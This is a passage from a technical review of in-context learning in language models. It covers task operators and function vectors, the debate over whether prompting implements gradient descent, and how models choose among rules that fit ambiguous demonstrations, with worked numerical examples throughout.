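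The task operator in the last column is Xiong and colleagues' alternative. It starts from an exact description of how demonstrations change the output of an attention head. Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, separating the demonstrations from the rest of the prompt turns its output $u$ into

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $u'$ is the output the head would give if it ignored the demonstrations, $w$ is the share of attention left for the rest of the prompt, and $b$ is what the head reads from the demonstrations. If a head puts 70% of its attention on the demonstrations, $w$ is 0.3. The examples add information and also reduce the influence of everything else, an effect that one can rewrite as an implicit weight update.

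A function vector adds the same vector to every query. The task operator also rescales what each head reads from the current query. It does this in every layer, both at the query's own tokens and as the model generates its answer. Some tasks need the operator at these positions. When Xiong and colleagues applied it only to the fixed wording around the query, Qwen3-4B's score for reversing sequences fell from 39.1% to 7.8%, while its translation score stayed at 67.2%.

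The operator uses averages taken over other queries, so its success shows that much of the demonstrations' effect is similar from one query to the next. This doesn't mean that the model compresses every task into something compact, because the operator stores values for every head in every layer, far more than one vector holds.

The failures also have a theoretical explanation. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. Xiong and colleagues summarise its proof as showing that adding such a vector can express only rank-one rules, in which every output is a multiple of one fixed direction.

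### Correlation and cause in larger models

An intervention gives stronger evidence of how a model does a task than finding information about the task in its activations, but what it shows depends on the kind of intervention. Removing a component tests whether the model needs it, as long as no other component compensates. Inserting a vector tests whether later layers can use it, which they might do even if the model normally relies on something else.

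In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared causal and correlational evidence in models with up to 72 billion weights. They gave the models examples of seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, in three formats: English word pairs, French or Spanish word pairs, and multiple-choice questions. They chose one set of attention heads using Todd and colleagues' causal method and another by correlation, picking heads whose outputs were similar for prompts that shared a relation, whatever the format.

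The two methods' top 20 heads had no overlap in Llama-3.1-70B and only one head in common in Qwen2.5-72B. Function vectors from word pairs were also nearly unrelated to those from multiple-choice questions about the same relation, so the vectors encoded the format as well as the relation.

The difference affected what the vectors did. In one test on Llama-3.1-70B, the prompt mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". An antonym vector taken from English word pairs raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. An antonym vector taken from multiple-choice questions mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points. Vectors built from the heads chosen by correlation raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from.

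These models therefore contain a fairly abstract representation of a relation, which later layers can use when an experimenter inserts it. But the attention heads that contribute most to few-shot answers carry a narrower representation that depends on the layout of the examples.

### Structure that models form but struggle to use

The relations in these experiments were familiar from pretraining. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested a structure that existed only in the prompt. The researchers placed 16 unrelated words on a 4-by-4 grid and took a random walk between neighbouring squares, writing down each word along the way. After enough steps, words on neighbouring squares had similar vectors inside the model, so the vectors reflected the layout of the grid.

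The researchers then added examples of a rule on the same grid, such as mapping each word to the word two squares below, and asked four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights to apply the rule to a new word. The models scored only about 40%. For a one-square rule, picking a random neighbour from the walk would score 33%. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%. Much of their difficulty was therefore in using the layout rather than learning the rule.

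The models reliably predicted the next word of the walk when the walk was part of their own reply and they only had to continue it. They struggled to do even this when the walk was in the user's message and their reply began a few tokens later, although their vectors reflected the grid about equally well in both cases.

Lepori and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models scored near-perfectly when given the coordinates. The models all date from 2025, so the result may not hold for later models.

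The researchers call the unused representations "inert". They based this conclusion on the models' answers and on measurements of their vectors, but did not alter the vectors. The grid pattern might be a by-product of attention mixing information between neighbouring words, and the model might predict the next word by some other means. A more direct test would be to alter the pattern and check whether the predictions change, as Balcells and colleagues did for beliefs about hidden states.

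## Whether learning in context is a form of gradient descent

A prompt leaves a model's weights alone, but several research groups have argued that a transformer reading demonstrations still carries out gradient descent. On this view the transformer adjusts a small model that exists only in its activations while it processes the prompt. The idea is attractive because researchers understand gradient descent far better than they understand in-context learning. It covers three claims of very different strength:

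- Some setting of a transformer's weights would make it carry out gradient descent on the examples in its prompt.
- Small transformers arrive at such weights when researchers train them on prompts made of regression problems.
- Language models pretrained on ordinary text do the same.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) object in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the evidence researchers cite for language models learning in context by gradient descent often comes from transformers that were specially built or trained.

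### A gradient step in one layer of attention

The simplest construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Suppose a prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), each an input followed by its output, and the query is 3. The rule is to double the input. A learner that doesn't know this can start with the model $wx$ and a weight of $w = 0$, and measure its error as

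$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2$$

One gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weight to

$$w' = w - \eta \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

With $w = 0$, the sum is $(-2 \times 1) + (-4 \times 2) = -10$. A step size of 0.1 therefore moves the weight to 1, and the prediction for the query is 3. The right answer is 6, which a step size of 0.2 would have given.

An attention head can reach the same prediction without computing a weight. It scores each example by multiplying the example's input by the query, then adds up the outputs in proportion to the scores:

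$$0.1 \times \big(2 \times (1 \times 3) + 4 \times (2 \times 3)\big) = 3$$

Gradient descent computes $0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) \times 3$, which is the same product with the brackets in a different place.

Standard attention also passes the scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues leave softmax out, which gives what is called linear attention. Softmax would turn the scores 3 and 6 into proportions of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the head would output 3.9. It could not output 6 without later rescaling, because a weighted average of 2 and 4 cannot be more than 4.

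A second layer can take a second step. Since the implied weight isn't stored anywhere, the first layer subtracts the output that weight predicts from each example's output, which leaves (1, 1) and (2, 2). Another step on these remainders, with a learning rate of 0.1, adds 0.5 to the implied weight and raises the prediction to 4.5.

The gradient-descent construction works only if each input shares a token with its output, whereas in text they are separate. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that an attention layer can first combine each pair into one token. When they trained a two-layer model on alternating inputs and outputs, it matched one gradient step, not two, as if the first layer copied and only the second learned. Just before the model reached that level, the first layer's vectors became much more sensitive to the neighbouring token. The model learned to copy in this way only when the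 first layer used softmax. Induction heads also rely on an earlier head that copies from a neighbouring position.

To fit curved functions, a transformer also needs a feed-forward network, which can turn each input into a set of features. Attention can then take a gradient step on a linear model of those features. Transformers with this design learned to fit sine waves, and their predictions closely resembled those of a network whose last layer takes one gradient step.

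Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) showed in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that a transformer layer can move numbers between positions, multiply them, divide them and add them. They combined these operations into a step of gradient descent on one example at a time. The same operations can also carry out ridge regression, although the model then needs much longer vectors. Since a transformer could run either method, the fact that it could run gradient descent gives little reason to think that it does.

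The one-layer construction also depends on the length of the prompt. If the two examples each appeared twice, the sum would double, and a step size of 0.2 would give 12 instead of 6. Von Oswald and colleagues avoid this by averaging over the $N$ examples, which puts $\eta/N$ into the layer's weights. Shen and colleagues ask how a model with fixed weights could use the right $N$ for each prompt. The problem didn't arise in most of von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, because every prompt had ten examples. Standard attention may avoid it, because softmax divides by a total.

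### What small transformers learn

Training might never find the weights that a hand-built construction uses. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random linear functions of ten inputs, then compared its predictions on 10,000 new functions with those from one gradient step of the best size. The two agreed almost perfectly. After a correction for scale, the trained weights were so close to the hand-built ones that averaging the two left the loss unchanged.

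The trained layer and gradient descent also showed the same sharp rise in error when the inputs were larger than in training. A fixed step size can overshoot on larger inputs. In the doubling example, if the inputs and outputs were three times as large, a step size of 0.2 would move the weight to 18 instead of 2.

The evidence is strong for this one-layer model. Deeper models did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, so they were also doing something else. Plain gradient descent works poorly when some inputs vary much more than others. Suppose a rule has two coefficients and the example inputs are (10, 0) and (0, 1). With a step size above 0.02, the first coefficient moves further from its correct value at every step. With a step size of 0.01, the first coefficient is exactly right after one step, but the second has moved only 1% of the way to its correct value.

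Preconditioned gradient descent rescales the gradient, in effect using a different step size for each direction. Von Oswald and colleagues use a related method they call GD++, in which each layer also transforms the inputs to even out such differences:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\,x_j$$

Here $X$ holds all the example inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\gamma$ and the step size tuned for every layer, GD++ matched a trained five-layer model almost perfectly. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing linear regression mathematically. GD++ matched the trained model less closely when von Oswald and colleagues put back softmax and the other parts of a standard transformer.

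Akyürek and colleagues did use standard transformers, trained on linear functions of eight inputs. They compared each model's predictions with those of several textbook methods, and the best match depended on depth:

- With one layer, the closest match was a single gradient step, though it was not a good match.
- With two to four layers, it was ridge regression.
- With eight or more, it was least squares.

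For almost any number of examples, the squared difference between a 16-layer model's predictions and those of least squares was less than 0.01. When noise was added to the outputs, the best match became ridge regression with exactly the penalty derived from Bayes' rule. The belief-updating account therefore predicts the behaviour of these models at least as well as gradient descent does.

A single gradient step is much too weak to explain how well deep transformers perform. Garg and colleagues included a similar method among their baselines, estimating the coefficients by averaging $y_i x_i$ over the examples. For 20 examples with 20 random inputs each, a single gradient step has an expected error of $21/41$, or about 0.51, even with the best step size, compared with 0.02 for their transformer.

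But gradient descent eventually reaches the least-squares answer if it takes enough steps. This holds even with fewer than eight examples, when many linear functions fit perfectly. Least squares by convention picks the one with the smallest coefficients, and gradient descent starting from zero ends up at the same function, as did Akyürek and colleagues' transformer. The two methods can therefore be distinguished by how quickly their predictions improve, but not by their final predictions.

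Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use its curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. In the doubling example the curvature is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, and dividing 10, the size of the gradient, by 5 gives the correct weight, 2, at once. With many coefficients this division becomes the inversion of a matrix. A network could approach the inverse gradually, using only multiplication and subtraction. For one coefficient, the rule is

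$$z \leftarrow z\,(2 - 5z)$$

which brings $z$ closer and closer to $1/5$. The prediction for the query is $3 \times 10 \times z$. The table starts both methods at a prediction of 3.

| Stage | Gradient descent, step size 0.1 | Second-order method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 5.98 |
| 5 | 5.81 | 6.00 |

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method rather than gradient descent, because they improve at the faster rate of second-order methods. Gradient descent might halve the remaining error at each step. A second-order method squares the relative error, so an error of a half becomes a quarter, then a sixteenth, then less than half a percent.

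The deeper models learned an iterative method that works better than plain gradient descent, and researchers disagree about whether to call it an improved version of gradient descent or a different method. The dispute is partly about names, since GD++, a variant of gradient descent, also corrects for curvature.

Akyürek and colleagues also looked for traces of the calculation inside a trained model. They trained small networks, called probes, to recover particular quantities from its activations. The probes could first recover the sum $\sum_i x_i y_i$, which is 10 in the doubling example, around layer 7, and the least-squares coefficients around layer 12. This order fits a calculation that builds up to the coefficients. But gradient descent from zero and the least-squares formula both start with that sum, so finding it is not evidence for one over the other.

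### The case for implicit fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, tried to extend the argument from these small transformers to pretrained language models. They start from an identity for linear attention. Let $q$ be the vector that a head uses to score other positions, $k_i$ the vector it compares with $q$ at demonstration token $i$, and $v_i$ the vector it reads from that token. If the head's output without demonstrations is $W_0 q$, its output with them is

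$$W_0 q + \sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q) = \Big(W_0 + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\,q$$

The sum in brackets acts like a change to $W_0$. A gradient update to a network layer has the same form, so Dai and colleagues treat the vectors $v_i$ as gradients and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

The identity is correct for linear attention, but it holds for any vectors, including those in an untrained model. In a real gradient step, $v_i$ must be proportional to the learner's error on an example. Von Oswald and colleagues choose their weights so that it is. Experiments are needed to show whether pretraining also produces such weights.

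Dai and colleagues therefore compared prompting with actual fine-tuning on six classification datasets, using up to 32 demonstrations and two GPT models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. To make fine-tuning as similar to prompting as possible, they trained on the same demonstrations once each, in the same order, and updated only the matrices that produce the $k$ and $v$ vectors.

Their first measure was the share of queries corrected by fine-tuning that prompting also corrected, counting only queries the model got wrong without examples. This share was 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one, but prompting's much higher overall accuracy could explain much of this overlap. On SST-2, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with demonstrations in the prompt. To go from 70.5% to 92.7%, prompting had to correct at least three quarters of the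 original errors, so it would have covered most of fine-tuning's corrections even if the two methods had nothing in common.

Dai and colleagues also measured changes inside the models. For each layer, they computed how prompting and fine-tuning changed the output of attention, and took the cosine similarity of the two changes, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, compared with about zero for random changes. Fine-tuning also made the models' attention to the words of the query more like their attention under prompting.

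As further evidence, they added a term to attention modelled on momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward and often speeds up training by gradient descent. In a model with 350 million weights, this raised average few-shot accuracy on six datasets from 51.9% to 54.7%. However, the term also gives recent tokens more influence, which earlier research had found helpful for language models, so the gain may not come from a connection with gradient descent.

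### Problems with the measurements

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) re-examined the similarity scores in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples. The subtraction then doesn't fully remove the output without examples, and what remains makes unrelated changes look similar. If two changes in unrelated directions are each $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as the output without examples, their true similarity is about 0, but the scaled version gives 0.25. That is higher than either of the averages Dai and colleagues reported, although the exact figure depends on the size of the changes. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

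Deutch and colleagues also ran the comparison on untrained models, which can't learn in context. On the corrected measure, an untrained model scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five datasets. A similarity of this size can therefore arise without a learned form of gradient descent.

The result was less clear for attention patterns. When the researchers compared changes in attention instead of the raw patterns, the trained model scored higher on three of the five datasets, in one case 0.31 to 0.05. The untrained model scored only slightly higher on the other two. Prompting and fine-tuning may therefore overlap somewhat in where they direct attention.

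Fine-tuning and in-context learning also differ in how information flows between layers. In fine-tuning, the update to an early layer depends on what all the later layers do with its output. When a model reads a prompt, information flows only forward, so an early layer cannot use what a later layer has computed. Deutch and colleagues devised a variant of gradient descent that removes this difference, in which each layer predicts the next token itself and is updated using only its own error. This variant resembled prompting more than ordinary fine-tuning did, with average similarity scores of 0.17 against 0.10 for attention outputs and 0.34 against 0.27 for changes in attention.

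Those scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues warn that the variant's larger updates might account for the improvement. The changes produced by the two forms of gradient descent also had similarities of only roughly 0.1 to 0.2 on most datasets, so a low score against one form is weak evidence against the others.

The objection about layers applies only to the idea that prompting imitates fine-tuning of the language model itself. In von Oswald and colleagues' account, the transformer adjusts a small linear model whose gradient is simple enough for one layer to compute, so no information has to pass from later layers back to earlier ones. Deutch and colleagues point out that the two accounts use "gradient descent" to mean very different things, and their results don't settle whether the small-model account is correct.

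Shen and colleagues challenge both versions. One of their objections, that the hand-built weights look nothing like those of real models, is weak. In a model with vectors as long as LLaMA-7B's, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the constructed matrices would be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices have to match their construction, and a model could do the same calculation in rotated coordinates, where few entries would be zero.

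Another objection is that language models give different answers when the same demonstrations appear in a different order. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the gradients of all the examples, so their order makes no difference, and the same is true of the sum in the doubling example. The models' sensitivity to order therefore rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent.

Sensitivity to the order of the examples doesn't rule out gradient descent that takes one example at a time, as Deutch and colleagues reply. Suppose the second example were (2, 5) instead of (2, 4), so that no single weight fitted both. With a step size of 0.1, one step on each example gives a weight of 1.12 in the original order and 1.10 in reverse. Dai and colleagues had fine-tuned one example at a time. Shen and colleagues tested the effect of order by giving LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations in ten different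 orders. The output probabilities varied considerably more across orders under prompting than under two common methods that update the weights in sequence. This counts against a close match between in-context learning and either method, at least with the settings they used.

They also compared the outputs of prompting and fine-tuning directly, using LLaMA-7B on four datasets with one to eight demonstrations. They fine-tuned either the whole model or a single matrix in one layer, where the earlier constructions suggested there might be a hidden linear model. For each query, they counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two methods shared. Two prompts with the same demonstrations in a different order shared more of these tokens than prompting shared with any kind of fine-tuning.

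This comparison has a serious weakness, because the fine-tuning ran through the few examples 200 times. With eight examples, the fine-tuned model classified only 42% of news articles correctly, against 69% with 512. Shen and colleagues attribute the poor results to overfitting, which means fitting the training examples too closely to perform well on new ones. They also found that models fine-tuned with different step sizes, or for different lengths of time, mostly shared few tokens with one another, so two runs of gradient descent would often fail the same test. The experiment shows that prompting differs from prolonged fine-tuning on a few examples, but prompting could still involve a few steps of gradient descent on a hidden model. Shen and colleagues describe the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent as an open hypothesis.

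### Writing a prompt as a change of weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for the weight change that would have had the same effect on the output as the prompt, rather than trying to identify what the model computes. The model never carries out this implicit weight update, and the formula doesn't require linear attention.

Let $a$ be the output of an attention layer at the query when the prompt has no demonstrations, and $a_D$ its output when the demonstrations are present. The feed-forward network that follows begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix $W$. An update $\Delta W$ can replace the demonstrations if

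$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_D$$

Subtracting $Wa$ from both sides leaves $\Delta W\,a = W(a_D - a)$. Many matrices satisfy this, and the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_D - a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ confirms the result, because $a^\top a = \|a\|^2$ cancels the denominator. Every row of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of $a^\top$, so the matrix has rank one, or is zero if the demonstrations have no effect. The formula fails only if $a$ is zero.

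A case with two dimensions makes this easier to check. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a_D = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The demonstrations have shifted the attention output by $(2, 1)$, and $W$ turns this shift into $(4, 1)$. Since $\|a\|^2 = 2$, the update is

$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

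The old weights with the demonstrations give $W a_D = (7, 2)$, and the new weights without the demonstrations give the same result, $(W + \Delta W)\,a = (7, 2)$.

In most transformers, part of the attention output also bypasses the feed-forward network, so the update must also add a vector to the block's output, much like a function vector. With one such pair of changes for every layer, Dherin and colleagues reproduced the outputs of a ten-layer transformer to within about one part in a million. Because the formula is exact, this result confirms the algebra and arithmetic but is not evidence about how the model learns.

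An update that reproduces the prompt's effect for one query generally fails for another. Suppose a second query gives $a = (1, -1)$ and the demonstrations shift it to $(2, 0)$. The network should then receive $W a_D = (2, 0)$. But the update above has no effect on $(1, -1)$, because $1 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) = 0$, so the network receives $(-1, -1)$ instead. The weights therefore have to change with every query and every token the model generates, whereas ordinary fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries.

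Dherin and colleagues tried to get around this by fitting a single update to many queries at once. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the more queries they fitted the update to, up to 100, the more closely it reproduced the prompt's effect on 100 new ones. This suggests that much of the prompt's effect was common to all queries, as Xiong and colleagues found with their task operator in language models. However, linear regression is a particularly easy case.

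The paper also describes the updates as gradient descent. Adding the prompt's tokens one at a time gives a sequence of matrices $W_0, W_1, W_2, \ldots$, and each change can be written as a gradient step on some loss. In the revised version, Dherin and colleagues grant that this would be true of any sequence in which each matrix is the last one plus something. If the change is $G_i$, the loss

$$L_i(W) = -\frac{1}{h}\,\mathrm{tr}(G_i^\top W)$$

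has the gradient $-G_i/h$, where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. A step of size $h$ then produces exactly the change $G_i$. A single weight that moved from 0 to 5 and then to −3 for no reason would count as gradient descent on the losses $-5w$ and $8w$, with a step size of 1.

The formula also applies to untrained models and to prompts with no task in them. A follow-up, *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), extends the method to newer designs and again chooses the loss so that its gradient equals the required update. A loss would be informative if it measured error on the task and were not constructed from the required update. Dherin and colleagues derive such a loss only for linear attention with specially chosen weights, where the update reduces to a single least-squares gradient step, as in von Oswald and colleagues'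 construction.

Their comparison with real fine-tuning tests something the algebra doesn't guarantee. They took a transformer trained on linear regression and computed the implicit update as the number of examples in the prompt grew. Separately, they fine-tuned the model's feed-forward weights on the same examples by gradient descent. The error on new inputs fell similarly under both methods, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in closely similar directions.

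Deutch and colleagues' experience suggests repeating the comparison with an untrained transformer as a control, to see how much of the alignment remains. The original comparison also used a model trained on the same kind of task as the one in the prompt, so it supports the claim about small trained transformers more than the claim about language models. The corresponding test for a language model would be whether the implicit updates from ordinary demonstrations align with fine-tuning more closely than those of an untrained model do.

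## Which rule a model picks when several fit the examples

The six reviews labelled 1 and 0 fitted a rule about sentiment and a rule about subject equally well. Si and colleagues gave similarly ambiguous prompts to two versions of GPT-3, the original model and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, and the test had 1,200 inputs for which the two possible rules gave different labels.

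### Preferences the examples do not explain

For each dataset, the researchers set the usual label against a rival feature. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that followed the usual label.

| Usual label | Rival feature | GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Subject (film or restaurant) | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| Sentiment | Length | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Sentiment | Final punctuation mark | 98.3 | 99.1 |
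| Whether one sentence follows from another | Genre of the text | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Shared words | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | First verb of the question | 39.8 | 79.7 |
| Whether a comment is toxic | Average of several features | 45.8 | 45.9 |

The original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 almost never used length or punctuation when they could use sentiment. But only text-davinci-002 clearly preferred sentiment to subject, the choice in the thriller example. On sentence pairs, the original GPT-3 usually followed the shallower feature. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks.

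Scores near 50% are hard to interpret, because a model that can't use either feature gets the same score as one that is equally likely to use either. The toxicity results probably reflect a lack of ability. When the researchers steered text-davinci-002 towards using the religious group mentioned in a comment, it followed that feature up to 94% of the time. When they steered it towards using toxicity, it averaged 61% at best.

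### Steering the choice

Si and colleagues tried four ways of steering a model towards a particular rule. They described the rule in an instruction, replaced the labels 1 and 0 with descriptive ones such as "short" and "long", added a fixed sentence to each demonstration giving the reason for its label, or replaced half of the demonstrations with ones that fitted only that rule. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 then followed the rival feature instead of sentiment.

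| Rival to sentiment | No steering | Instruction | Descriptive labels | Reasons | Decisive examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 7.6 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| Length | 1.4 | 18.9 | 72.3 | 57.4 | 23.9 |
| Capitalised words | 1.6 | 38.3 | 12.8 | 44.0 | 43.8 |
| Final punctuation mark | 0.9 | 15 | 3.4 | 49.5 | 2.0 |

Almost any hint switched the model from sentiment to subject, but no method made it reliably use punctuation. Even with eight demonstrations that contradicted the sentiment rule, it followed sentiment 98% of the time. The belief-updating account can hardly explain this, even with a low prior on punctuation. If one label in a hundred is wrong under each rule, eight such examples should multiply the odds in favour of punctuation by $99^8$, or about nine quadrillion. More likely, the model never treated punctuation as a possible rule. Si and colleagues suspect that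 some features are harder for models to recognise.

Instructions did not help the original GPT-3. Averaged across all the datasets, they lowered the share of answers that followed the rival feature from 46.9% to 44.5%, while decisive examples raised it to 65.5%.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* compares ambiguous demonstrations, which fit several rules, with decisive ones, which point to a single rule. For each task, it uses two, four or eight demonstrations of one kind and keeps the queries and layout the same. Two models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, were more accurate with the decisive demonstrations, and the gap generally grew with the number of demonstrations. Bayes' theorem predicts this, since ambiguous demonstrations leave the odds between the rules unchanged.

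### Narrow rules and simple rules

Evidence can also favour one rule over another when every example fits both. Suppose someone picks numbers at random from a hidden set between 1 and 100, and the first two are 2 and 8. They could come from the even numbers or from the powers of two. If a set $h$ has $|h|$ members, the probability of drawing $n$ particular numbers from it, with repeats allowed, is

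$$p(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

The range contains 50 even numbers but only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so the two examples are $(50/6)^2$, or about 69, times as likely under the narrower rule. Two draws from all the even numbers would probably have included one that isn't a power of two, such as 38.

In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-mini on a task psychologists call the number game. They gave the model 255 sets of one to four numbers and asked, for each set, whether each number from 1 to 100 belonged with it. They compared the model's answers with existing data from people and with a Bayesian model that considered both mathematical rules and ranges of neighbouring numbers.

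Given a single number, such as 15, people accepted some nearby numbers and some multiples of five, but o1-mini accepted few numbers other than 15. With four examples, o1-mini's answers matched the Bayesian model's about as closely as people's did. The version of the Bayesian model that best fitted o1-mini's answers left out the prior and used only the set with the highest likelihood. For a single 15, that is the set containing only 15, which has a likelihood of 1, compared with 1/20 for the multiples of five. The Bayesian model fitted people's answers better when it averaged over many possible sets.

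Some of this difference may arise because the human figures are averages over at least nine people, which would look like a mixture of rules even if each person had picked only one. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B showed less systematic patterns than o1-mini, so the result doesn't describe language models in general.

Training can make a model assign more sensible probabilities to the possible answers. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model write more than 10,000 everyday scenarios, such as a series of matches between players of unknown strength, and turn each into a program that calculated the probability of every answer. They then fine-tuned small models to reproduce those probabilities. The fine-tuned models came much closer to the programs' estimates on scenarios with new patterns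 of evidence, where Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than an untuned Llama-3-8B. These scores measure agreement with assumptions that a language model wrote into the programs, but the fine-tuned models' estimates also moved closer to people's.

A preference for simple rules can arise in much the same way as a preference for narrow ones. For example, a fair coin gives any particular sequence of six flips with three heads a probability of $1/64$. The hypothesis that the coin has some unknown bias, with all biases equally likely, includes the fair coin as a special case. But it also includes coins that nearly always land heads, so its average probability for the sequence is only $1/140$. The sequence therefore favours the simpler hypothesis by a factor of about 2.2, even with no built-in preference for simplicity.

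Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) report in *In-Context Occam's Razor* that transformers trained on tasks of varying complexity prefer the simplest rule that fits the examples. The tasks used linear regression and Markov chains, where a complex rule can always imitate a simpler one. For example, a chain in which the next symbol depends on the last two can produce anything that a chain depending only on the last one can. The transformers still identified the right level of complexity. GPT-4 showed a similar preference when the researchers tested it on rules with true-or-false inputs.

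Models don't always pick the rule that people would call simpler. A program that checks for an exclamation mark is far shorter than one that judges sentiment, yet both GPT-3 models picked sentiment. If they were picking the simpler rule, it was simpler in terms of concepts they had already learned.

### Rules and resemblance

A learner can also label a new input without choosing a rule, by comparing it with the earlier examples on all their features and giving it the label of those it most resembles. This is exemplar-based generalisation. Rule-based generalisation instead uses the fewest features that explain the labels. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, tested which kind of generalisation transformers use.

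Their design also works with reviews. Suppose the examples include positive food reviews and positive film reviews, all labelled 1, and negative film reviews, labelled 0. The query is a negative food review, the combination missing from the examples.

| | Food | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 1 |
| Negative | ? | 0 |

Sentiment alone explains every label, so a rule-based learner answers 0. For an exemplar-based learner, the two labels tie, because the query shares its subject with a review labelled 1 and its sentiment with a review labelled 0. Without the positive film reviews, the examples would be as ambiguous as the original six.

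Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on pairs of number lists, which gave the models no reason to favour one feature over the other. In one experiment, the labels stayed fixed throughout training, so the model had to store them in its weights. It then answered the missing combination purely by rule. In another, the model first learned to use examples from its context, with new labels in every sequence. When it was then given the three combinations as context, it split its answers evenly between the two labels. The context also contained a third label, which the model could have picked if it had been guessing, so the even split suggests that it answered by resemblance to the examples.

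The result was different for a language model with 70 billion weights. Its inputs were colour and shape words, and the labels were nonsense words. The researchers first checked whether the model already preferred one feature by using examples that favoured neither, and it leaned towards colour. When only one feature explained the labels, the model followed that feature more often than before, whether it was colour or shape, so it was at least partly following a rule. The increase was smaller for a model with 7 billion weights, and there was hardly any for one with 1 billion.

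Training the small transformers on sequences that required a rule made them more rule-based, but making them larger did not. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many rule-like patterns, which only larger models pick up. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one family of language models, and the researchers could not run the matching experiment on information stored in those models' weights.

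An attention head that copies labels from similar examples, like the fuzzy induction heads that Olsson and colleagues found, would produce exemplar-based answers. Relying on similarity is sensible when there are too few examples to identify a rule, but a rule is safer when an example happens to share irrelevant features with the new input.

### Testing a guess

In all these experiments, the model has to work with the examples it gets. A person who was unsure about the reviews could ask how a positive film review should be labelled. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this kind of enquiry in 1960 by telling people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and letting them propose other triples to work it out. Many guessed "even numbers increasing by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12. These fitted, but the hidden rule was "any increasing sequence", and only a triple that broke their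 own rule, such as 1, 2, 3, could have revealed the mistake.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in Wason's task with words, since models have probably read about the original. A model might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates, when the hidden category is animals. On each of up to 20 turns, it either guesses the category or states its current hypothesis and proposes three more items. A positive test uses items that fit the hypothesis, and a negative test uses items that don't. The starting examples encourage a hypothesis that is too narrow, which only a negative test can expose.

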